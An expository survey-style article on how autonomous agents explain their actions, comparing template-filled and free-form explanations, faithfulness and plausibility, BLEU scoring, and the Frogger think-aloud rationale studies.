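# Template-Based and Free-Form Explanations from Autonomous Agents, and How Agents Learn Reasons from People

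## What template and free-form explanations are, and how they are judged

An autonomous agent, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car or a program that plays arcade games, is a system that chooses a series of actions based on what it observes. At each step, it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action, which changes the situation. The rule that picks the action is the agent's policy, which can be written as a function a = π(s) from a state s to an action a. Engineers sometimes write the policy by hand. In other cases, the agent learns it through reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The resulting policy is often a neural network, and nobody can tell from its many numbers why it chose one action over another.

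Someone who works next to such a machine will still want to ask, "Why did you do that?" The question is about one action in one state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and separates methods that explain a single action from those that explain a run of behaviour or a whole policy.

An agent can give a one-sentence explanation using a template or free-form text. A template is a fixed sentence with slots that a program fills with data about the state or the decision, such as "I turned [direction] because [obstacle] blocked the path." For a free-form explanation, a program composes the sentence word by word without a fixed pattern. Templates are easy to check, but they leave many situations unexplained. Free-form text can cover almost anything, but it may be false about the situation or about why the agent acted.

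### What to say and how to word it

Explaining something requires choosing what to say and how to word it. In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) point out that research on natural language generation, the branch of computing that turns data into text, has long treated these as separate tasks, and they apply the same distinction to explanations. A template fixes the wording and usually the possible contents too, because an engineer has to decide in advance which slots exist and when the sentence applies.

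Van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune (2005) illustrate templates with a train announcement in *Real versus Template-Based Natural Language Generation*. Given a record that train 306 leaves Aberdeen at 10:00, a program fills in the template "[train] is leaving [town] now" by looking up the two slot values in a table. The sentence is only appropriate near 10:00, so the template needs a condition for its use, and past or future departures need their own templates. Their soccer-reporting program, GoalGetter, attaches such a condition to each template. For example, one template turns a record of player, minute and type of goal into a sentence about a penalty, and the program may use it only if the reader already knows the match result and has not yet been told about this goal.

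Van Deemter and his co-authors doubted that any important difference remained between template systems and supposedly principled ones. They argued that the former had come to fill slots recursively and apply grammar rules, while the latter took many shortcuts. They described the template systems to challenge the common view that templates are a crude substitute for "real" language generation, hard to maintain, monotonous and without a basis in linguistics.

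They were probably right about wording. But both kinds of system in that debate started from a record of facts and then expressed it, and neither had an obvious way to report a goal that the record did not contain. Later free-text generators often have no separate step for selecting facts. They produce content and wording together, one word at a time, so the text can include a hallucination, a statement that the input does not support. The opposition that looked false in 2005 is therefore real again, because template systems and these generators differ in how they produce content. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces the same shift, from templates and hand-written rules, through neural networks that map one sequence to another, to today's language models.

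Some explanations fall between templates and free text. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 explanation datasets, distinguishes free text from "structured" explanations, whose writers must follow constraints such as using certain words from the input. People also write template-like explanations without being asked to. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to explain why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Many answers took the form "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", which fits any unrelated pair without explaining why the two are unrelated. The team searched for such patterns and collected new explanations for the 11% that matched. Wiegreffe and Marasović object that a template-like explanation need not be wrong, and that some tasks suit a fixed structure.

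### Coverage, clarity, accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

Coverage is the share of an agent's decisions that a method can explain. Clarity is how easily a reader takes the right meaning from an explanation. A clear explanation can still be uninformative. Clinciu and colleagues asked people to explain three small diagrams of cause and effect, then had other people rate the explanations from 1 to 7 for clarity and for informativeness, meaning how relevant the content was. For a diagram linking clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, "The grass is getting wet" earned a median of 7 for clarity and 1.5 for informativeness. A fuller explanation of the same diagram scored 3 for clarity and 7 for informativeness. Such cases were uncommon, however, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.82 across the whole collection.

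An explanation is accurate if it is true of the situation and the action, and faithful if it reports what caused the action. Suppose a delivery robot stops at a kerb and outputs "I stopped because a cyclist was crossing." If a cyclist was crossing but the robot stopped because a power-saving routine cut the motor, the explanation is accurate about the street but not faithful. Now suppose the street was empty and the robot stopped because its camera software mistook a shadow for a cyclist. The same explanation is then faithful, since it names what triggered the stop, but inaccurate, since there was no cyclist. An explanation is valid if it is both accurate and faithful.

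Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for often confusing it with faithfulness. In their worst case, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason that played no part in the prediction. They also considered a separate text generator trained on human explanations to explain another model's decisions. This training makes the text plausible but doesn't guarantee that it is faithful.

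That matters for agents because so much of the available training text consists of rationales. A rationale is a natural-language reason for an action, of the kind a person would give, and it need not report how the agent decided. An accurate rationale can still help a passenger who wants to know what in the traffic calls for braking, even if the car's network reacted to something else. It would not help an engineer repair the network in that case, because the engineer needs to know what the network reacted to.

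Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights do not show how the system reached its answer.

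The remaining option is to test the model's behaviour. If an explanation names the cyclist, an experimenter can delete the cyclist from a simulated street and see whether the robot still stops. Such tests assume, among other things, that one part of the input can be changed without disturbing the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will fail on some inputs. They call for judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem, since different indirect tests can lead to different conclusions.

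### A worked example: silence against error

A hypothetical delivery robot makes 100 decisions in a day. Its template method produces a sentence for 40 of them, and 38 of those sentences are accurate. A free-text generator produces a sentence for all 100, and 80 are accurate.

| Invented figures, per 100 decisions | Template | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 40% | 100% |
| True explanations | 38 | 80 |
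| False explanations | 2 | 20 |
| No explanation | 60 | 0 |
| Accuracy when there is an explanation | 38/40 = 95% | 80/100 = 80% |

The template is more accurate, but free text gives more than twice as many true explanations. Which method is better depends on how harmful missing and false explanations are. Suppose each unexplained decision does harm s, each false explanation does harm e, and a true explanation does none. The template's total harm is then 60s + 2e a day, and free text's is 20e. Free text does less harm when 20e < 60s + 2e, which means a false explanation is less than 10/3 times as harmful as an unexplained decision.

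A wrong answer does little harm to a customer who wonders why a parcel took a detour. If an error is twice as harmful as silence, the total harm is 64s for the template and 40s for the free text, where s is the harm of one silence. After a collision, a false reason could lead an investigator to send the wrong part for repair. If an error is ten times as harmful as silence, the totals are 80s for the template and 200s for the free text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that in high-stakes cases like this, fluent but unfaithful text may mislead more than no explanation would.

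The two accuracy figures also cover different decisions. The template gives no explanation in 60 cases, which may be the hard ones. The free-text generator could be right on all 40 cases that the template covers, making it more accurate than the template there, and right on only 40 of the other 60. Its overall accuracy would still be 80%. A fair comparison therefore needs the free-text score on the template's 40 cases as well as the overall figure. If the user wants faithful explanations, fewer than 80 may qualify, and no one can estimate how many fewer from reading the sentences.

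### Where the reasons come from

Explanation systems get their reasons from four sources: the person who acts, an onlooker, an engineer's rule, or another model. Wiegreffe and Marasović instead sort their datasets by who or what supplied the text, whether crowd workers, experts, students, the researchers themselves or an automatic process. Their "crowd" category includes both a set of 2,000 explanations for arcade-game play and BDD-X, a set of about 26,000 explanations of driving. But one such training set came from players thinking aloud during games of Frogger, and these players know things that a person watching someone else's drive can only infer.

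A player's reason explains why the player took an action. An agent with its own policy may take the same action for a different reason. If it then repeats the player's explanation, that explanation can be accurate but unfaithful to the agent's own reason.

The reasons people give are a fallible standard. The workers in Camburu and colleagues' project saw the correct answer before they justified it, much as an onlooker sees what someone did and then works out a reason. The researchers graded 1,000 of the workers' explanations by hand and put the error rate at 9.62% overall and 19.55% for pairs in which one sentence follows from the other. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) gives examples from the same dataset that merely repeat the claim, or that infer "bikes on a stone road" from a mention of a bike competition.

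An engineer writes a rule that links a condition to a sentence. If the same condition also selects the action, the explanation is faithful by construction, provided the code does what the engineer thinks it does. If the engineer instead wrote the rule to describe a network that had already learned its own policy, the rule is a hypothesis about how that network chooses actions.

Another model can supply explanations in place of the engineer. A surrogate model is a simple, readable model, such as a decision tree, that engineers fit to imitate a complex policy. Its fidelity is the share of decisions on which it agrees with the original. In one case Saulières describes, deeper trees came closer to the original agent's performance but were harder to interpret. A path through the tree shows why the tree chose an action, but the policy may have chosen it for different reasons, even if the two agree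 on every action. Language models can also write reasons for another system's actions or their own. Some produce a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the action or answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues regard language models' accounts of themselves as highly plausible but questionably faithful.

### Encoder-decoder networks

Researchers train explanation generators on action-rationale pairs, each of which joins a state and an action to the reason given for that action. For years the usual learner was the encoder-decoder network, which maps an input sequence to a sequence of words. The encoder processes the input item by item and condenses it into a list of numbers. The decoder starts from that list, assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and outputs one word, then repeats the process with that word as further input until it produces an end marker. For an input x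 and a sentence y₁ … y_T, the network computes P(y | x) as the product of the terms P(y_t | y₁ … y_{t−1}, x), and training raises this probability for the sentences people wrote. Camburu and colleagues built such a network for their sentence pairs, with a vocabulary of about 12,000 words. A later version added attention, which lets the decoder reweight the input words at every step instead of relying on a single summary, and the share of correct explanations rose from 49.8% to 64.27%. For an agent, x would encode the state and the action. The training objective favors the words a person would probably use, but it has no term for whether they are true or for what the policy computed.

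### The BLEU score

BLEU, a common automatic score for generated text, comes from machine translation. It compares a generated sentence with one or more reference sentences, usually written by people, and counts matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. If p_n is the share of the generated n-grams that also occur in the reference, the standard score is B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4), which researchers often multiply by 100. The factor B lowers the score of output that is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "the robot stopped because the path was blocked" and the network outputs "the robot stopped because the path was clear". The shares are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, and their product is 1/2, so the output scores 84 out of 100 even though it gives the opposite reason for stopping. "Something stood in its way, so it waited" is a fair paraphrase of the reference but scores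 0 because the two sentences have no words in common.

The problem is not limited to short examples. The first explainer that Camburu and colleagues built had a BLEU score of 22.40, almost the same as one human explanation scored against two others (22.51). Among cases where the network predicted the right answer, they judged only 34.68% of its explanations correct by hand. Their attention model scored 27.58, above the human figure, but more than a third of its explanations were still wrong. BLEU ranked their three models in the right order but did not show how often their explanations were correct.

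Other studies also cast doubt on BLEU. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgement from 34 papers. He found that the evidence supported using BLEU as a diagnostic check on translation systems, but not to evaluate other kinds of system or individual texts, which include an agent's answer to "why did you do that?" *e-ViL* (2021) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations about images, and on one of its datasets BLEU did not correlate significantly with the ratings. Scores that compare meanings through learned word representations did better in Clinciu and colleagues' study, though the best of them correlated with informativeness at only 0.39.

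The score is least informative when the reference sentences are themselves templates, because a network that has memorised a template's fixed words gets most of the available score even when it fills the slot with the wrong thing. In *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), generated explanations scored above 90 against template references, but adding explanations made the classifier's predictions worse.

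## Agents that fill templates from their own decision rules

An agent that fills a template from its own decision rule doesn't need training sentences or a BLEU score, because an engineer can check each slot against the rule. But it is hard to put the rule into a form that fits the slot, because a robot's controller works with distances, joint angles or network weights, and a person next to the robot wants to hear about parts and obstacles.

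Hayes and Shah (2017) presented a system that makes this conversion in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. They applied it to controllers written as if-then code, reinforcement learning that stores its values in a table, and deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network. They wanted coworkers to be able to anticipate a robot's behaviour and find faults in it without reading the code.

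### From a question to a sentence

The system accepts a few fixed forms of question, such as "When do you [action]?", "What do you do when [condition]?" and "Why didn't you [action]?" It matches a person's question to one of these templates and extracts the action or condition in the slot. For example, it turns "When do you merge left?" into a search for the states in which the agent merges left.

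To find those states, the system runs the controller, often in simulation, and logs each step as a triple (s, a, s′) of the state, the action and the next state. It then separates the logged states in which the agent took the action in question from those in which it did something else.

Raw states mean little to most people, so an engineer writes a set of predicates beforehand. A predicate is a yes/no test on a state, with a phrase attached. For example, the predicate "A vehicle is to my left" might be true whenever a sensor detects a car within 30 metres in the left lane. The predicates turn each state into a short list of yes/no answers.

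Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) used the technique on a simulated highway car in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*. The example below uses their car's rule for merging left, with invented distances. L, F and R are 1 if there is a vehicle to the left, in front and to the right, respectively, and 0 if there is not.

| State | Nearest vehicle: left, front, right | L | F | R | Merges left? |
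|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 m, 70 m, 90 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 80 m, 70 m, 10 m | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 60 m, 20 m, 75 m | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 4 | 90 m, 15 m, 12 m | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 8 m, 70 m, 60 m | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 12 m, 80 m, 9 m | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 7 | 10 m, 25 m, 70 m | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 8 | 5 m, 18 m, 11 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

Copying out the three "yes" rows gives a correct but clumsy rule, where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

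(¬L ∧ ¬F ∧ R) ∨ (¬L ∧ F ∧ ¬R) ∨ (¬L ∧ F ∧ R)

Boolean minimisation looks for the shortest formula of this kind that has the same truth table. The standard method, the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, merges rows that differ in a single answer, since that answer makes no difference to the action. States 3 and 4 differ only in R, so they merge into ¬L ∧ F. States 2 and 4 differ only in F, so they merge into ¬L ∧ R. Only ¬L ∧ F covers state 3 and only ¬L ∧ R covers state 2, so the rule needs both:

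(¬L ∧ F) ∨ (¬L ∧ R)

There are now four conditions instead of nine. The system replaces each symbol with its phrase and fills the template "I [action] when [conditions]". The result is "I merge left when no vehicle is to my left and a vehicle is in front of me, or when no vehicle is to my left and a vehicle is to my right."

The algorithm dates from the 1950s and is still in use. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) uses it to shorten the goals that a program passes to a learning agent. Published explanations are not always as short as they could be. Booth and her co-authors quote a sentence from Hayes and Shah's system about a robot that inspects parts. The robot looks in the middle when the stock feed is off, or when the feed is on and the robot has detected no part and is looking high. The condition that the feed is on is logically redundant,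 because the rule covers the same states without it.

To answer "Why didn't you merge left?", the system compares the current state with similar states in which the car does merge. In state 7, one vehicle is in front of the car and another is to its left. The closest merging state, state 3, differs only in having no vehicle to the left, so the system answers "because a vehicle is to my left."

Such summaries can reveal that a controller is dangerous. Booth and colleagues also built a deliberately bad driver, whose summary included merging left when a vehicle was to its left and its exit was not next. A passenger could spot that fault without reading the code.

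However, the log may not contain every row. Suppose the car never encountered state 4, with vehicles both in front and to the right. If the system counts the missing row as a "no", no rows can merge, and the sentence needs two clauses of three conditions each. If the system leaves the row open, as Quine-McCluskey allows, it can still produce the short sentence, but that sentence then covers a situation in which the car has never been observed.

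### Justifying a choice from norms

Hayes and Shah's system summarises an existing policy. The agent in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) instead plans its actions from written norms, so the rules that justify a choice are the ones that produced it.

Their example is a shopping robot whose owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot has enough money for one of them. It could also walk out without paying. Two rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (**G**) and "eventually" (**F**) to ordinary logic, govern its behaviour:

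1. ⟨o⟩. **G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
2. ⟨o⟩. **F** (leave ∧ holding(o))

Rule 1 forbids leaving the store with an unpaid object, and rule 2 asks the robot to leave with the objects its owner wants. The symbol ⟨o⟩ means that the robot incurs a cost for each object for which the rule fails. Rule 1 has the higher priority, so no amount of success on rule 2 can make up for a theft. The costs of four possible plans are:

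| Plan | Violations of rule 1 | Violations of rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Take both, pay for one | 1 | 0 |

The robot minimises violations of rule 1 first and then violations of rule 2. Buying the glasses ties with buying the watch as the best option, and the robot buys the glasses.

When a person asks why something happened, the program first checks whether it did. If it didn't, the program corrects the question. If it did, the program looks for an alternative course of action in which it would not have happened. If there is none, it fills the template "it was impossible for me to …". Otherwise, it compares the costs of the two courses and picks a template for saying that the alternative was worse or equally good.

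For example, a person asks, "Why did you not leave the store while holding everything?" The robot answers that it could have, "but that would have broken more important rules." If the person asks how, the robot lists the steps: pick up the glasses and the watch, buy the watch and leave. In response to a further question, the robot identifies the rule it would have broken by leaving with glasses it had not bought.

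When asked "Why did you buy the glasses?", the robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and on request it describes buying the watch instead. The choice was a tie, so the robot had no reason to prefer the glasses, but a generator trained on human rationales might well have produced one.

Kasenberg and colleagues assume that actions have deterministic effects, that the robot knows those effects, and that it has computed and carried out an optimal plan. Under these assumptions, the "worse" answer is provably correct. The robot uses the same costs to choose its plan and fill the template, so the explanation is also faithful. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue for this design in *Explaining in Time* on the grounds that its explanations track the robot's actual decision-making.

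The program also assumes that the robot's plan is the best one, so it never checks whether an alternative might have been better. A robot that had planned badly would have no template for reporting it. Chance would be another problem, because one choice could then lead to many outcomes and the program would need to compare many alternatives.

The conversion to English can also lose part of a rule's meaning. The program renders ⟨o⟩ as "every", so rule 2 comes out as an obligation to leave the store holding everything, when it actually makes the robot bring as many things as it can. The team chose the simpler wording to keep the sentences from becoming needlessly complex. The program can only convert formulas that consist of one "always" or "eventually" in front of a list of conditions joined by "and", with at most one general term such as "everything", so a robot could follow a more complicated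 rule without being able to put it into words.

To test the sentences, the team showed five written dialogues to each of 89 people. Some read the full system's answers, some read vague answers that mentioned no specific norms, such as "The alternative was impossible", and some read word-for-word renderings of the formulas. Readers of the full system's answers gave higher ratings for how well they understood the message and the robot's decisions. They also reported more trust than readers of the literal renderings, but the difference in trust between them and readers of the vague answers fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). Participants rated their own understanding, and the study did not check whether they could predict what the robot would do next.

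### Do the sentences help people?

In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) tested whether people played better chess after reading reasons for a program's moves. The program was Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than the average person. Its utility function scores a position as a weighted combination of more than 100 factors, such as how many legal moves a player has and whether a pawn can safely advance to the far side of the board.

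Das and Chernova put the factors on a common scale, sorted them by weight and inserted the top few into a scripted sentence. The script had one wording for factors in favour of a move and another for factors against it. If a player proposed a move that ranked in the bottom third, the program displayed a warning with reasons against it. A second version also included whether a move captures a piece, gives check or leads to checkmate, which the utility function did not represent explicitly. It gave these three facts more weight than Stockfish's own factors.

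The researchers recruited 68 people who knew the rules of chess and analysed the results of 60. The players fell into four groups:

- no help
- the best move highlighted on the board
- the highlighted move with reasons from Stockfish's factors
- the highlighted move with reasons from Stockfish's factors and the added chess facts

Each person played nine short endgames a day for three days. The first three and last three games each day were tests without help, and the middle three were practice with whatever help the person's group received.

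Players who read reasons based on Stockfish's factors alone did not do significantly better than players who had no help or saw only highlighting. Players whose reasons also included the added chess facts had a significantly higher win percentage than both of those groups. They also chose better moves than the players with no help, but not significantly better than the players who saw only highlighting.

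The two groups that read reasons did not differ significantly from each other in play, so the study does not show that the added facts made the difference. With only about 15 players in a group, it could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the result makes sense given what a beginner can use. A beginner who reads "This move leads to checkmate" can look for checkmates in the next game, while a sentence about mobility may accurately describe the engine's calculation without teaching a novice much.

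Winikoff (2026) asked whether a shorter explanation works better in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has a tree of goals and plans, with conditions on when each plan is available. Winikoff's method explains an action by collecting the goals it served, the conditions that held or failed, and the preferences between options.

In one example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. It fetches its own staff card on the way to the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six items, including that the colleague is not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the person asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer contains only two items, that its own card was available and that it prefers to use that one. This is a contrastive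 explanation, which leaves out anything that did not affect the choice between the two options.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to see how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. As full explanations grew past ten items, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length.

He then ran an online survey about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Software selected the reasons, and a person put them into English. Of 161 responses, 104 remained after checks for inattentive or inconsistent answers. Participants saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Those who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems roughly half a point more on a five-point scale than those who read full explanations.

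Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. All six actions were sensible, so the survey did not test whether either kind of explanation helps people notice a bad decision.

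Participants favoured the shorter, contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario the robot turned a half-cooked pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." The software had compared this with tossing the pancake in the air, but Winikoff suggests that many readers had no such alternative in mind. They may have wanted to know why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, which only the full explanation addressed, by telling them that the first side was ready. Wording also matters. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), readers predicted an agent's next action better from a language model's explanations than from templates.

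### The limits of validity by construction

The usual argument for templates is that they are valid by construction, because the program copies facts from the decision into the slots. That holds only if the predicates and the model of the policy are right and the rule is short enough to read.

A predicate can be wrong in its test or in its phrase. If a sensor mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, the highway car's explanation will be faithful but inaccurate, like the delivery robot's when it mistook a shadow for a cyclist. If an engineer attaches the phrase "a vehicle is to my left" to the sensor on the right, every sentence about that sensor will be grammatical but false, and the code will run without an error message. Winikoff's survey seems to contain a slip of this kind. In two scenarios the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation includes "I have a task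 to guide the first responder". The mistake may have come from a label in the tree or from the person who wrote the English sentences.

The model of the policy matters most when Hayes and Shah's method describes a neural network. Suppose every nearby vehicle in front of the car had its brake lights on during the logged runs, and the network learned to react to red lights. The explanation "I merge left when a vehicle is in front of me" would match the whole log but leave out the cause. An engineer could test the explanation by simulating a vehicle ahead with its brake lights off and checking whether the car still merges.

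An explanation that uses the agent's own numbers may still cover only part of the decision. Stockfish chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions it reaches. If the search finds a forced checkmate, that determines the choice regardless of the pawns' value. An explanation built only from the utility function's factors could then include real numbers from the engine but omit the reason for the move. In such cases, the checkmate fact that Das and Chernova added from human expertise may have been closer to the cause than the factors they took from the engine.

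Boolean minimisation cannot always produce a short rule. If an agent acts whenever an odd number of its predicates are true, any two "yes" rows differ in at least two answers, so the algorithm cannot merge any of them. The rule then needs four clauses for three predicates and 512 for ten. Real controllers are rarely that hard to simplify, but researchers who applied the method unchanged to teams of robots found that it produced redundant information and scaled poorly.

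Booth and colleagues tested how well people read rules made with the Hayes-Shah technique. Each of 25 participants answered 60 questions about the highway car, an emergency triage procedure and a hand game. For each question, they read a rule and a situation and judged whether the agent would take a certain action. They answered 92.6% correctly, in about half a minute per question. Longer rules made them slower and less confident but not significantly less accurate. Twenty-three of them found the phrase "none of" particularly hard.

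That accuracy applies only to rules that people were willing to read. In pilot studies, participants would not engage with two of the longest logical forms, so the researchers dropped them. One of these forms lists every "yes" row of the truth table, which is what the system would print if it skipped minimisation.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 participants to read temporal-logic rules for a team in a simple game of capture the flag and judge whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants could answer that every such plan would win, that no plan could satisfy the rules, or that the rules allowed a loss. They averaged 45% correct, compared with the third they would get right by guessing. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve their accuracy. When the rules allowed a loss, people were wrong more often than right, perhaps because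 they found one winning plan and stopped looking.

Much of the gap between 92.6% and 45% comes from the difference in tasks. Checking whether a rule applies to one situation takes a few yes/no answers, but checking that a rule is safe requires thinking through everything it permits. A passenger who asks why the car merged left has the easier task, while a safety inspector who asks whether the car could ever merge into another vehicle has the harder one. A correct template sentence may help the passenger but give the inspector false confidence. Siu and colleagues found that even participants familiar with formal methods were about as confident when wrong as when right.

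This method assumes that the predicates can describe the situation. Suppose the highway car moves left on an otherwise empty road to let an ambulance pass from behind. No vehicle is within 30 metres to the left, in front or to the right, so the three predicates give 0, 0, 0. State 1 in the table has the same values, but there the car stays in its lane, and the system has no predicate that describes the difference.

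If it marks the row as "yes", minimisation produces "I merge left when no vehicle is to my left", which is false on every ordinary empty road. If it marks the row as "no", the earlier sentence does not change, but a passenger who asks about the ambulance manoeuvre gets a list of conditions that did not hold. The safest output is a fixed message that the agent cannot explain this action, which avoids a false explanation but leaves some actions unexplained.

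An engineer can repair this case by adding a predicate for an emergency vehicle behind the car. That doubles the truth table from 8 rows to 16, and a table for twenty predicates would have more than a million rows. The engineer also can't add the predicate until someone notices the gap, and until then the agent keeps encountering situations that its predicates do not describe. Researchers have measured how often this happens to a rule-based explainer in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man.

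## The Frogger agents: learning reasons from players who thought aloud

Researchers can collect reasons from people who do the same task and train a network to produce similar ones, instead of writing predicates one at a time. Upol Ehsan, Brent Harrison, Larry Chan and Mark Riedl tried this in 2017 with Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then hop across a river on logs to reach a landing spot at the top of the screen.

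The Frogger researchers treated explanation as translation. A program that translates French into English learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Their program learned from game states and actions paired with English rationales. It used an encoder-decoder network with attention, the kind Camburu and colleagues used for their sentence pairs. However, a translator preserves the meaning of a French sentence, and it is not obvious that a game state and an action contain a reason to preserve.

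### How the agent chose its moves

The agent that played Frogger learned by tabular Q-learning. For each state s and action a, it stores a number Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward if it takes a in s and plays well afterwards. After every move it corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. The trained agent takes the action with the highest entry for its current state.

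Those numbers contain very little that a person would accept as a reason. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that loses reward for being close to stairs. By the end of training, its values are higher along another route, but they don't record that the stairs were the reason. A literal report of the robot's decision would be that one action had a higher expected value than another, which is true but almost useless to a bystander.

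### The first network learned from a grammar

For the 2017 version, 12 players supplied 225 action-rationale pairs. That is very little text for training a neural network, so the team used the pairs to write a grammar that could generate more. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, describe the result as semi-synthetic, with rules that followed the frog's behaviour in the game and sentences that resembled what the players had said.

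For example, such a grammar could have a rule that applies when the frog moved up and the cell ahead was empty. The program would pick one phrase from each bracket in "[The road / The way] ahead is clear, so I [hop / jump] forward," which gives four possible sentences with the same meaning.

Each training example paired a sentence from the grammar with a triple (s, a, s′) of the state, the action and the next state. Because the input includes s′, a sentence can describe the result of the move, such as the frog landing on a log. The agent had only s when it looked up its values, so a sentence that depends on s′ includes information the agent did not use to choose its action.

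To score the network, the team used BLEU to find the grammar rule whose sentences were closest to each output. They discarded outputs that scored below 0.7 on BLEU's scale of 0 to 1. They counted the rest as accurate if the closest rule was the one that applied in that situation. This is a better use of BLEU than most because the score is only used to identify a rule, not to measure quality.

The team tested the network on three maps with different densities of obstacles and compared it with a baseline that always gave the most common rationale:

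| Map | Network | Most common rationale |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.777 | 0.168 |
| Second | 0.687 | 0.204 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.178 |

The network learned which kind of sentence goes with which kind of situation, but on the second map nearly a third of its scored sentences matched the wrong rule. The grammar would have scored 1.0 on every map, since it supplied the correct answers. Anyone who wanted explanations for that version of Frogger could have used the grammar alone. Because the network had learned to reproduce hand-written rules, its output was close to template text, with errors that the templates would not have made.

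Ehsan and Riedl call this phase an existence proof, which seems fair. It showed that a network could map game states to English that people found satisfying, but not that one could learn from how players actually talk.

Some of the players' style did remain despite the grammar. Quartz's *This AI translates its internal monologue for humans to understand* quotes one output as "Looking forward to a hopping spot to jump to catch my breath." As the reporter pointed out, the program was not looking forward to anything. It was in a situation like one a player had described in those words. Riedl told Quartz that the system predicts how a person would describe its situation.

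The grammar also made engineers a bottleneck again, because writing one takes so much work. For this reason, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues dropped it in *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents* and instead collected enough speech from players to train on directly.

### What people can report while they act

The think-aloud method comes from psychology. A researcher gives someone a problem, asks them to say whatever comes to mind as they solve it, and works out from the transcript the steps they took. Psychologists used the method in the 1960s and 1970s to study how people solved chess and other problems, and think-aloud reports informed the General Problem Solver, an early computer model of human reasoning.

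The method later fell out of favour in cognitive science, mainly because it is laborious. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people playing an arithmetic game. Two of the researchers took over eight hours on average to code 50 recordings by hand. At that pace, the whole set would have taken 816 hours. A language model coded all of it in under two hours for $74, though it agreed with the two researchers somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

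People also forget to talk. Wurgaft and colleagues used software to prompt participants who went quiet, but still discarded almost a fifth of the recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the task. Participants who thought aloud took about seven seconds longer per problem than a silent control group. They also solved slightly fewer problems, 49% against 53%, but that difference was not quite significant.

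In the strict form of the think-aloud method, people report their thoughts but not their reasons. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) set out the standard distinction in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*. A person doing mental arithmetic already has the intermediate results in mind as words and only needs to say them. Someone picturing a shape has to find words for it, which takes a little longer. A reason for an action is often not in mind at all, so the person has to retrieve it from memory or construct it on the spot. The psychologists who set the rules for the method excluded such reasons.

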